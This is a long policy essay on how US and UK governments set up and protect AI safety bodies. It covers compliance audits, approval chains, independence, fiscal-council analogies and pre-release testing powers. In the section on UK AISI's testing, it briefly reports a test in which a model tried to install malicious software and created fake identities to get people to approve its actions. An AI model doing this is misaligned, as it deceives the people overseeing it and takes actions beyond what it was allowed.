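*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. This is a better record than the Stanford researchers found, partly because GAO could question officials as well as search agency websites, and partly because it left out small agencies.

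Inventories were common by then, but they were not accurate. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and only five agencies gave complete information about every use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO also confirmed that the White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to write regulatory plans.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them and the other 16 had carried out none, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GAO's public list still shows 31 as open, although its notes on individual agencies date from 2024.

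For comparison, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that agencies across the government had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. Agencies had carried out 11% of the AI recommendations after only 19 months, so they may still catch up. But many of these agencies had told GAO they would finish by January 2025, and they had already missed that date.

One of the four successes is also doubtful. GAO had asked OMB for a public roadmap of its coming AI policies. In July 2024 GAO accepted President Biden's October 2023 executive order as a substitute, because it listed actions for OMB with deadlines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet that July GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented.

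The duties have kept accumulating. As of July 2025, GAO had found 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it, and ten groups with some role in overseeing or advising on AI. It did not test whether agencies had met the requirements. OMB and the White House science office, which are responsible for many of them, declined to meet GAO's staff, though the science office sent written comments.

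### Better results with a template and a named officer

Biden's 2023 order contained more than 100 requirements. Under it and the guidance OMB issued in March 2024, each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan or state in writing that it didn't use AI. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked the results in October 2024.

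Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement, compared with 12% for the regulatory plans two years earlier. The 24 biggest agencies had all done so, 19 of them on time. However, much of the apparent improvement comes from looking at large agencies, since only 55 of the 266 agencies in the study had published either document.

The improvement among large agencies still looks real, because departments such as Commerce and Transportation had failed to publish the earlier plans. Agencies now had a named person to do the work, a template to fill in and a clear deadline. The White House also tracked progress on a public website, and generative AI had become a political priority in the meantime. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement, but they overlapped, so it isn't possible to say which mattered most.

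The plans also covered harder questions less fully. Of 42 agencies with compliance plans, 37 mentioned an internal board to oversee AI, and 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI. Only 14 mentioned safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards would work.

Many chief AI officers had little time or money. Of the officers agencies had publicly named, 89% already held another significant post, often as head of information technology or data. About 65% of agencies requested no specific AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Agencies that requested money to support the new officers asked for an average of $270,000, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

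Wang and colleagues report that the White House claimed to have met every deadline in the 2023 order. GAO supported this for a small sample, finding that agencies had fully implemented 13 requirements on management and hiring. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) checked independently and could not confirm that nine requirements, 13% of those they checked, had been met. They also found that some activities the White House listed as complete did not match anything in the order.

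When Trump revoked the order, OMB replaced the guidance based on it. GAO listed the duty to have a chief AI officer among the requirements still in force in July 2025. But agencies had to publish a new AI strategy by September 2025, only a year after their compliance plans were due, so a duty can change before officials have finished carrying out the previous version.

The new guidance still leaves agencies a lot to work out. HSToday's *GAO* reports that, as of January 2026, OMB had fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in agencies' use of AI. For example, OMB tells agencies to have a policy on privacy and AI but doesn't specify which known risks the policy should cover.

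### An office with money but an unfinished strategy

Unlike most agencies, the Department of Defense had an entire office for AI, with a large budget. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, published by the department's Office of Inspector General in November 2024, found that the AI office had been working on strategy and policy but needed to do more to ensure effective governance. Without strategy, policy and effective governance in place, the department might not get the full benefit of AI.

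The inspectors had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI products. After finding the problem with strategy and policy, they limited the review to that problem and left purchasing for a possible later evaluation. The review is therefore not evidence that the office spent its money badly, but it shows that an agency can have a named owner and plenty of money and still lack the policies that other parts of the organisation need before they can act.

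### Publishing documents and changing practice

The most recent check covers the AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025 with 103 recommendations for federal action. These recommendations are weaker than legal duties, although executive orders have since turned some into instructions. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 of the recommendations and partly implemented 54. Another 9 were in progress, and there was no public way to verify the remaining 33.

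About a third of the plan was therefore unverifiable, compared with 58% of the earlier duties. The two figures come from different researchers who used different categories, so the lower figure may not reflect an improvement. Under the plan, agencies did best when they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something, such as guidance or a call for applications. They did worse when a recommendation required construction, new money, or the agreement of other agencies, companies or foreign governments.

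Two of the examples concern safety directly. The US centre had published several evaluations of Chinese models, but there was no public evidence that other agencies used the findings when they bought AI or protected infrastructure. The plan also proposed stronger controls on companies that make synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement the plan had requested, and no system for these companies to warn each other about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret.

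Buying AI follows the same pattern. The government has negotiated contracts that make commercial AI systems easier for agencies to get. But after reviewing 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases for other agencies to use. All four agreed, although GAO's earlier recommendations show that agencies can agree and still not act for some time.

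### Why long chains of approvals can defeat a programme

An old argument in political science gives a more general reason why programmes fail after a government has adopted and funded them. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied how a federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, tried to carry out a programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, an online summary of the book, they observed that every programme passes through several decision points, and that officials need someone's clearance at each. Any refusal can stop the programme, so its chance of success falls quickly as the number of clearances grows, even when each is likely to be granted.

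The mathematics is short. Suppose a programme needs *n* approvals, each has a probability *p* of success, and no decision affects any other. The probability that all of them succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = pⁿ

A new fund for AI safety research might need 20 approvals, from lawyers, the finance ministry, security officials and others. If each approver has an 80% chance of agreeing, the fund has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of getting the first two approvals and an 11% chance of getting the first ten. Its chance of getting all 20 is only about 1%, even if nobody opposes it.

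| Chance of each approval | 5 approvals | 10 approvals | 20 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Governments often finish complicated work, although they would rarely do so if this were the full explanation. Political scientists therefore call it a paradox.

### Trying again

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that the model leaves out much of what officials do, such as persisting after a refusal. An official turned down in March can change the proposal and ask again in June.

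With three tries at each step, a step fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.992, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. Even two tries per step would raise the chance to 44%, from 1% with one try.

The extra tries add little time because most approvals still come on the first try. A programme that gets through all 20 steps needs about 25 tries on average. If each try takes a month and the steps follow one another, that means about 25 months instead of 20. Trying again improves the chance of finishing but doesn't make the process faster, which is a problem for safety tests because they go out of date quickly.

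Bowen's other tactics included packaging, which means getting several approvals together, and creating a bandwagon, in which early supporters win over later ones. Suppose the fund's 20 approvals are packaged into five meetings, each settling four. If each meeting has an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning all 20 approvals rises from 1% to 33%. A meeting of four departments may well be harder to win over than a single department, but packaging helps as long as each meeting's chance of success is above 41%, which is the chance of winning four separate approvals at 80% each.

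### Are the steps really independent?

The original model's result depends mostly on the assumption that no decision affects another. If all 20 officials wait for the finance ministry and then copy its decision, there is only one decision, and the fund has an 80% chance of approval. If the first official is 80% likely to agree, and that agreement makes each of the others 95% likely to agree, the chance is about 30%.

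Dependence can also lower the chance that the fund passes. Suppose one of five ministries, each equally likely, will have to pay for the fund, and that ministry refuses. Each ministry then agrees 80% of the time, but the fund never passes. An 80% chance of agreement at each step is therefore compatible with any overall chance from zero to 80%.

The calculation for three tries has the same weakness, since it assumes that a second request is as likely to succeed as the first, and some refusals are firm. If half of the 20% who refuse will never change their minds, persistence cannot raise the chance at each step above 90%, or the fund's total chance above about 12%. When a refusal is firm, the official has to remove the need for that approval or get someone with more authority to overrule the refusal.

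In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested the model and found that its result depended on its assumptions, its probabilities had no basis in evidence, and it fitted only one special kind of implementation. He also argued that success may require organisations to depend on one another. These are serious objections to using the 1% figure as a forecast, but they do not affect the more modest point that an extra veto, if separate from the others, can only reduce a programme's chances.

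The American record fits the model only in part. One agency's failure to publish its inventory did not stop another from publishing, so the inventories were not a chain. Many duties were also met late or incompletely, which the model cannot represent because each step either succeeds or ends the programme. The regulatory plans did form a chain, but it had only three steps: the committee had to identify the agencies, OMB had to issue guidance, and the agencies had to write the plans. There is no sign that anyone refused permission. Agencies never learned whether they were on the list, and nobody with enough authority made sure they did.

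### What a coordinating body could do differently

Some of this suggests a body that needs fewer approvals for each action. For example, it could get the finance ministry's approval once for a whole grant programme instead of for every grant. It could also bring departments that would otherwise comment in turn into a single meeting with a deadline. The aim should be to remove only duplicate approvals. Any refusal is a failure in the model, but an official who refuses a grant because the applicant has a conflict of interest has done a useful job, and so has a security officer who stops an unsafe test.

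A permanent body also has an advantage over a short-lived task force such as the Super Intelligence Force, which has little time to revise a proposal after a refusal. A permanent body can try again the next year if its mandate and money last that long. But it needs a way to take a firm refusal to a minister or the head of government, since asking the same person again will not help.

The calculation for three tries holds only if an official notices each refusal and tries again, which a chief AI officer with another full-time job may not do. Each duty should therefore have a named owner with enough time, money and authority to pursue it. The instruction should list the agencies it covers, define what they must deliver, and state what an agency with nothing to report should do. If the coordinating body also publishes which agencies have delivered and which have not, outsiders can check its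 claims, which they could not do for most of the 45 requirements in 2022.

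## Legal basis and independence

A coordinating body that publishes the names of agencies that miss deadlines will embarrass some ministers, and a testing body may find a dangerous flaw in a model that the government wants companies to sell. In both cases somebody in power has a reason to interfere. How well either body resists interference depends partly on the rules that set it up and partly on whether people in power respect them.

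A standing body's permanence depends on who could close it or change its work, and how hard that would be. Having no end date gives it little protection by itself. A minister can reverse an earlier minister's decision almost at once, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature, which is slower and happens in public. But the statute may protect only the body's existence, in which case a government can keep the office open with the same staff and give it different work.

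Independence is the ability to choose methods, reach findings and report them without permission from anyone who would prefer a different result. For an AI safety body, that means companies as well as ministers. "Independent" is too vague a word to check, but these questions have definite answers:

- Who appoints the head, and who can remove them?
- To whom does the body report?
- Who decides whether to publish its findings?
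- Who sets its budget?
- Who grants access to the models it tests?

### Measuring independence

Formal independence is the independence that an agency's governing rules guarantee, so political scientists measure it by reading those rules. *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) scored European regulators from 0 to 1 on features such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the agency's source of funding, then averaged the scores.

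An average like this is easy to check but can mislead. Suppose a minister can dismiss a body's head at any time, so the body gets zero on the question about its head but full marks on the other four questions above. Its score of 0.8 looks high, but a head who expects to lose the job over an unwelcome report may decide not to publish it, whatever the rule on publication.

Working independence is how freely the body acts in practice. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, Maggetti (2007) looked at regulators' dealings with politicians and companies, including how often people moved between them, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for working independence.

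Economists who study central banks often use a simpler measure of independence, how often governors are replaced. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover of governors was a better predictor of inflation. The measure is flawed because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may stay in office for decades.

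Nobody has measured AI bodies this thoroughly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six AI governance arrangements, including UK AISI, on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". One author made all the ratings and warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

### The US centre since 2023

The executive branch set up the US centre, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop. The centre survived the change of president in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials said its focus had moved to innovation and standards, MeriTalk reports. A year later it was still testing frontier models, so its work had changed less than the announcement suggested.

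The more serious interference came in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the centre's director in April. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

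Burns's background was a reasonable cause for concern, because he would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models. But a past job at an AI company was evidently not disqualifying in itself, since the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once led alignment work at OpenAI and was still in his post that summer.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November. Two departures in about three months would be extreme turnover for a central bank. But a department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so only Burns's removal is clear evidence of political interference.

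The centre also lost control over what it published. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre could still publish guidance, such as November's draft on measuring "uplift", but outsiders could no longer see how particular models had performed.

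In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, revealed that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of this, but outsiders would have almost no way to notice it while the assessments stay unpublished.

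The answers to the five questions do not fit well with the same story's description of the centre as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The administration controls the head, the reporting line and publication. Companies control access to their models, because an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to plan for early access but ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Only the budget depends partly on another body, Congress, which votes the money.

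### Two bills to write the centre into law

In February, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). An earlier version passed committee in 2024, MeriTalk reports. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the House. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

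Obernolte's main argument is continuity. He told a hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to set up its own agency. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, agreed that Congress should write the centre into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. Both men could therefore support a bill while wanting rather different centres.

The table compares the centre in November 2026 with the two proposals. The House column is based on the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the rewritten text put forward for the committee's vote. The Senate column is based on the section of the Senate bill that sets up the centre.

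| Question | US centre, November 2026 | House text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The administration; the White House removed one director within days | The Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term and no limit on removal | No separate head; the director of NIST is responsible |
| To whom does it report? | NIST and the Commerce Department, and informally a White House office | NIST and the Commerce Department, with a right to send advice directly to the White House; yearly report to Congress | NIST; yearly report to Congress on its consortium of outside organisations |
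| Who decides on publication? | The administration, which has stopped reports on models | The centre's director, who may publish but does not have to | The director of NIST, who may release combined, anonymous information |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress, year by year | Congress, year by year | Congress, year by year |
| Who grants access to models? | The companies | The companies | The companies |

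Neither bill would have prevented Burns's removal. Under the House text, the Commerce Secretary could dismiss a director as quickly as before, and a director with so little job security might not use the right to publish. The right still has some value, because a director who wanted to release a report could cite the law, and a minister who blocked the report would have to explain why to the committees that wrote the law.

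Transformer argues that legislation would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The proposed legislation supports the claim about survival much better than the claim about influence. It would require the Commerce Department to have a centre with certain duties, but it would leave in place almost every way of putting pressure on the centre.

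Under the Senate bill, if a company labels the material it supplies as confidential, only the company and the centre may have access to it. Staff could not pass it to a White House office, even informally. The rule might be too strict, because it would also stop staff from showing the material to an intelligence agency that could explain it. The House text forbids publication without the company's consent and forbids governments from using the information to regulate the company, but other officials could still read it.

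The Senate bill also lists 17 functions for the centre, from testing AI systems to choosing priority occupations for job training. A list this long lets the next administration change much of the centre's work without changing the law. For example, it could move all the staff from work on dangerous capabilities to work on watermarks.

A stronger bill could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons. American courts might strike down this protection, since the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, most directly in a 2020 case about the head of the consumer finance agency. A duty to publish would be legally safer. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, and to tell the committees whenever it withheld one for security reasons.

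The centre could also be moved out of NIST. The House text allows the Commerce Secretary to study this, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. Their reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of War would have its own conflict, because it is a large buyer of AI.

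Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by the start of December 2026, and bills that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing of any AI law as uncertain because of this divided government. It also lists more ambitious ideas, including an independent AI safety agency proposed by incoming senator Abdul El-Sayed.

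### The British promise

UK AISI also began with a ministerial decision, not an act of Parliament. In January 2025 the government promised to put it "on a statutory footing", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Nearly two years later, Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law, whereas the government changed the institute's name and emphasis only a month after the promise.

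Even if Parliament had passed the law, it might not have made the institute much more independent, because its stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with AI developers. A law of that kind would not have ended the 17-day block on new models in autumn 2026. In the same response, the government also promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and those rules could have mattered much more.

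UK AISI seems to be more independent in practice than its legal position suggests. For example, it published the results of Zero Energy, while the American centre could not publish its assessments. But the Zero Energy results were more embarrassing for OpenAI's competitors than for any British minister. A harder test would be whether UK AISI could publish a finding that contradicted government policy, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service.

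### What fiscal councils can teach

Governments have much longer experience of protecting unwelcome findings in public finance than in AI. A fiscal council is a public body that produces or checks budget forecasts, so that ministers cannot justify their spending plans with overly optimistic forecasts. Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has several protections that neither AI body has. Under a 2011 act, the Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its head. The OBR also has a legal right to government information and must publish its forecasts.

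In September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast, and the OBR could not insist on publishing one alongside them. In 2024 Parliament required the OBR to assess major measures whether or not the Treasury asks. An AI testing body needs a similar power to start work without an invitation. Otherwise, a minister can avoid a bad result by never ordering the test.

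*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that budget forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries with a fiscal council. An earlier study, *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014), linked better results to particular features of the councils, including independence from politics and a strong presence in public debate.

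These comparisons have a selection problem, because governments that already prefer honest forecasts are more likely to create a council. Suppose ten careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.2% of national income on average, and ten careless ones overestimate it by 1%. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones create councils, which have no effect on the forecasts. The average error is then 0.36% in countries with a council and 0.84% in countries without one, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that councils cut the error by more than half.

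Euro-area rules reduce this problem a little, because from 2013 they required governments to have independent bodies that produce or endorse forecasts. But governments could still choose how much money and protection to give those bodies, and they tightened their budget rules at about the same time. The studies make it plausible that independence improves forecasts, but don't establish by how much. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The OBR repeatedly predicted a recovery in British productivity that didn't happen.

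A law can protect a public body from one minister, but a government with a large majority can change the law. Hungary's fiscal council, which began work in 2009, had a basis in law and members with long fixed terms. After it criticised a new government's budget plans in 2010, the government removed its funding. The members' terms were of little use once they had no staff, and the government replaced the council with a weaker body.

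### The Climate Change Committee

The UK's Climate Change Committee is closer to an AI safety body in one respect, since it gives scientific advice on a long-term risk and cannot order anyone to act. Its advice has force because the Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to obtain it before setting a limit on emissions, give reasons if they set a different limit from the one recommended, and reply to the committee's yearly progress reports.

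Governments followed the committee's advice on the level of the first six limits. That is an impressive record, but agreeing to a distant limit is much easier than taking the steps needed to meet it, such as insulating houses, and the committee has often reported that policies were too weak. *The Influence of Climate Change Advisory Bodies on Political Debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined references to the committee in Parliament and found that members of all the main parties used it as a source of information. These references are some evidence of influence, but there is no way to observe what would have happened in Britain without the committee. The politicians who passed the act were also unusually willing to listen to climate advice.

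The committee's legal basis also has limits. The committee had only an interim chair for about two years from mid-2023, because the law doesn't require the governments that appoint the chair to act promptly. In October 2025 the leader of the opposition promised to repeal the whole act.

A duty on ministers to reply to its findings would suit an AI safety body. If UK AISI reported that a type of model could break into hospital networks, the responsible minister would have to publish an answer by a fixed date. This would place little burden on the government, leave the decision with elected politicians, and create a public record that outsiders could check.

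Neither the OBR nor the committee solves the problem of access, however. Parliament can order officials to give the OBR the figures it needs because the government already holds them, but an AI safety body needs models that belong to private companies, some of them in other countries. A safety test also can't be checked against a later result the way a forecast can be checked against the next year's accounts. Outsiders therefore need to see the methods, so control over publication matters even more for an AI safety body than for a fiscal council.

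### Is it better to be close to power?

Some people think an AI safety body should worry less about independence and more about influence with the head of government, because an independent report is useless if nobody with authority reads it. The American centre had little influence over that summer's decisions to restrict advanced models, although it had tested some of them. ABC News reports the argument that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

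UK AISI is the best example in favour. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart. As evidence that it also gets better results, Transformer notes that safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre.

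This doesn't show that closeness caused the success. UK AISI had nearly six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, which would help any institute find vulnerabilities. Companies also decide what to put in their safety documents, and the US centre may have reported flaws that remain secret.

The American case shows that distance from the head of government doesn't create independence either. The centre sat in a standards agency within a government department, and the White House still removed its director in four days. The centre had no legal protection, so its distance from the White House mostly made it easier to ignore.

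The effect of this contact on independence depends on whether it is used to report findings to the head of government or to send instructions back. Leung's position is public, and she can tell the prime minister directly about a dangerous result. The American arrangement is informal, so outsiders don't know what the White House may ask for. The House text offers a better version, in which the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and would have a place in White House meetings on AI policy. Combined with a duty to publish, this would give the centre access to the White House without letting the White House suppress its findings.

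Leung's double role still carries a risk, because an adviser may have to defend a policy that the institute's own test results give reason to doubt. The prime minister could get the same advice from a staff member who has no part in approving test results.

Closeness to a leader can also shorten a body's life, because the next leader may not want the same advisers. The Super Intelligence Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A president of the other party seems unlikely to keep it in that form.

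### An endowed body outside government

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes a research institution outside government to avoid political interference. It would have about 14 resident scholars, who would choose their own research, and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. A donor would give it an irrevocable endowment, and it would be located away from any political capital.

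He argues that every existing type of institution has a weakness. Governments can redirect their own bodies, and universities can close a centre, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Bodies that depend on industry money drift towards whatever all the companies can accept. He somewhat overstates his main American example, writing that the US AI Safety Institute was "dismantled and repurposed" within two years. Its successor kept many of the same functions and continued to test models.

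To spend $12 million a year at a rate of 4% of its endowment, the institution would need about $300 million to begin with. That is a lot for one donor, but the scholars would have more to spend each year than the US centre, which receives $10 million. They would also do very well on the questions about the head, reporting, publication and money, provided the trustees who choose the head are themselves independent.

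Wallsten would forgo access to unreleased models and training data, because he thinks his scholars can study incentives and institutions without it. That is reasonable for a theory of competition between AI companies. It works less well for the accident analyses he also plans, which are meant to establish facts everyone can accept, because the most important records of an accident usually belong to the company that had it.

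His model is the RAND Corporation, whose scholars helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. But RAND then depended heavily on contracts with the US Air Force, which gave its researchers secret information and an audience as well as money. The example therefore supports closeness to government at least as strongly as it supports an endowment.

An endowed institution could not replace a standing public body, since it would have no authority to bring ministries together and no special claim to access companies' models. But it would be better placed to judge such a body, because its scholars' salaries wouldn't depend on the government. They could examine whether a public testing programme had achieved anything and publish the answer even if the programme's officials objected.

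### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, and often the body it created, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The House text has one that takes effect five years after the bill becomes law, but the Senate bill's section on the centre has none.

The argument for a sunset clause is strong when a field changes quickly. A list of tasks written in 2026 may be out of date by 2031, and legislators rarely return to an old law without a deadline. A sunset clause also makes a bill easier to pass, because sceptics know they will get another vote. Texas has used sunset reviews since the 1970s. A commission reviews each state agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature keeps it. The state has abolished some agencies and changed many others this way.

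The weakness is that a body can lapse because legislators were busy or deadlocked. In 2015 the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, lost its power to make new loans for about five months, although majorities in both chambers later voted to restore it. An AI safety body would suffer well before the deadline. A good engineer might not join a laboratory that could close in 18 months, and a company that disliked the laboratory's tests could stall in the hope that it would close.

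Another problem with the House text is that the clause ends the whole section, including the rules that keep companies' information confidential, and makes no provision for material the centre already holds. A careful company lawyer might therefore advise against sharing much in the last year or two before the section ends. The centre itself might well survive, since the Commerce Department ran it for years without a statute, but it would again have no statutory basis.

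The text also does not require an independent evaluation before the five years are up. The Commerce Secretary would describe the centre's goals and measures of success in a yearly report, so Congress would have to decide on renewal mainly from the department's own account of its work.

A review clause would keep most of the benefits. Congress could order the GAO to evaluate the centre in the fourth year, vote on its mandate in the fifth, and let it continue if no new law passed. A useless centre might then stay open through inertia, at a cost of some millions of dollars a year. Closing a useful one by accident would probably do more harm, because its staff would leave for other jobs and its successor would have to persuade every company again to share its models.

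## Powers and access: should the tester also be the regulator?

UK AISI has to persuade companies to share their models because it has no legal power to demand them. Parliament could give it that power. Parliament could also let the institute block a release or fine a company, but that would make it a regulator, and companies might then become much more careful about what they tell it.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, and government testers suspect that a jailbreak makes it explain how to grow a dangerous virus. What the testers can do depends on how the government has divided testing from enforcement.

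### From a request to a consequence

UK AISI asks companies for early access to their models under a voluntary agreement. If a company agrees, researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public version and set the model difficult tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. They tell the company what they found but cannot stop a release. The company decides whether to repair the model, delay it or release it anyway. In one recent test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and created fake identities to get people to approve its actions. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

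A testing body can also work beside a separate regulator. The testers study the model and send their findings to the regulator, which checks whether the law allows it to act and, if so, orders the company to delay the release. Britain doesn't have this arrangement, but a parliamentary committee has proposed it.

The EU's AI Office both tests and regulates AI models. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through the office. Officials can start by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate an EU-wide risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts, and can demand technical access, including to source code. They can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from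 the EU market. A company that refuses access or disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step | UK AISI today | Tester beside a regulator | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The company agrees | The company agrees, or the regulator demands it | The company agrees, or the office demands it |
| If the company refuses | The institute goes without | The regulator imposes a penalty | The Commission imposes a fine |
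| Judging the result | The company | The regulator, using the testers' evidence | The office |
| Stopping a release | Only the company can | The regulator can | The Commission can |

The European powers mainly cover models that companies place on the EU market, so the office may have little authority over a model available only in the United States. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the act also divides enforcement between the office and national authorities, which could delay action against AI agents. Lawmakers wrote the act before agents came into wide use. By December 2026 the office had held its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well they work.

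### When British testers lost access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

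Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". But the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic's refusal might have been a one-off decision, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes.

Later that month it looked more like a policy, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The British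 test of Astra is consistent with that if the Americans had reviewed it first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the executive order of June 2026 had already provided for a voluntary preview for the US government, ahead of any other trusted partner.

British ministers spent the next few weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies, including at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the institute missed. Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence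 of any outcome".

Voluntary access survived, but only after intense diplomacy, and too late to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The main obstacle also seems to have been a foreign government, whereas most proposals for compulsory testing are designed to deal with reluctant companies.

A British law would therefore have helped less than Newton-Rex implied. A requirement to submit every model sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. For other models, companies would have had to choose between British law and a White House request, or delay their release in Britain. The US government can also block releases, as it did earlier in 2026 when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

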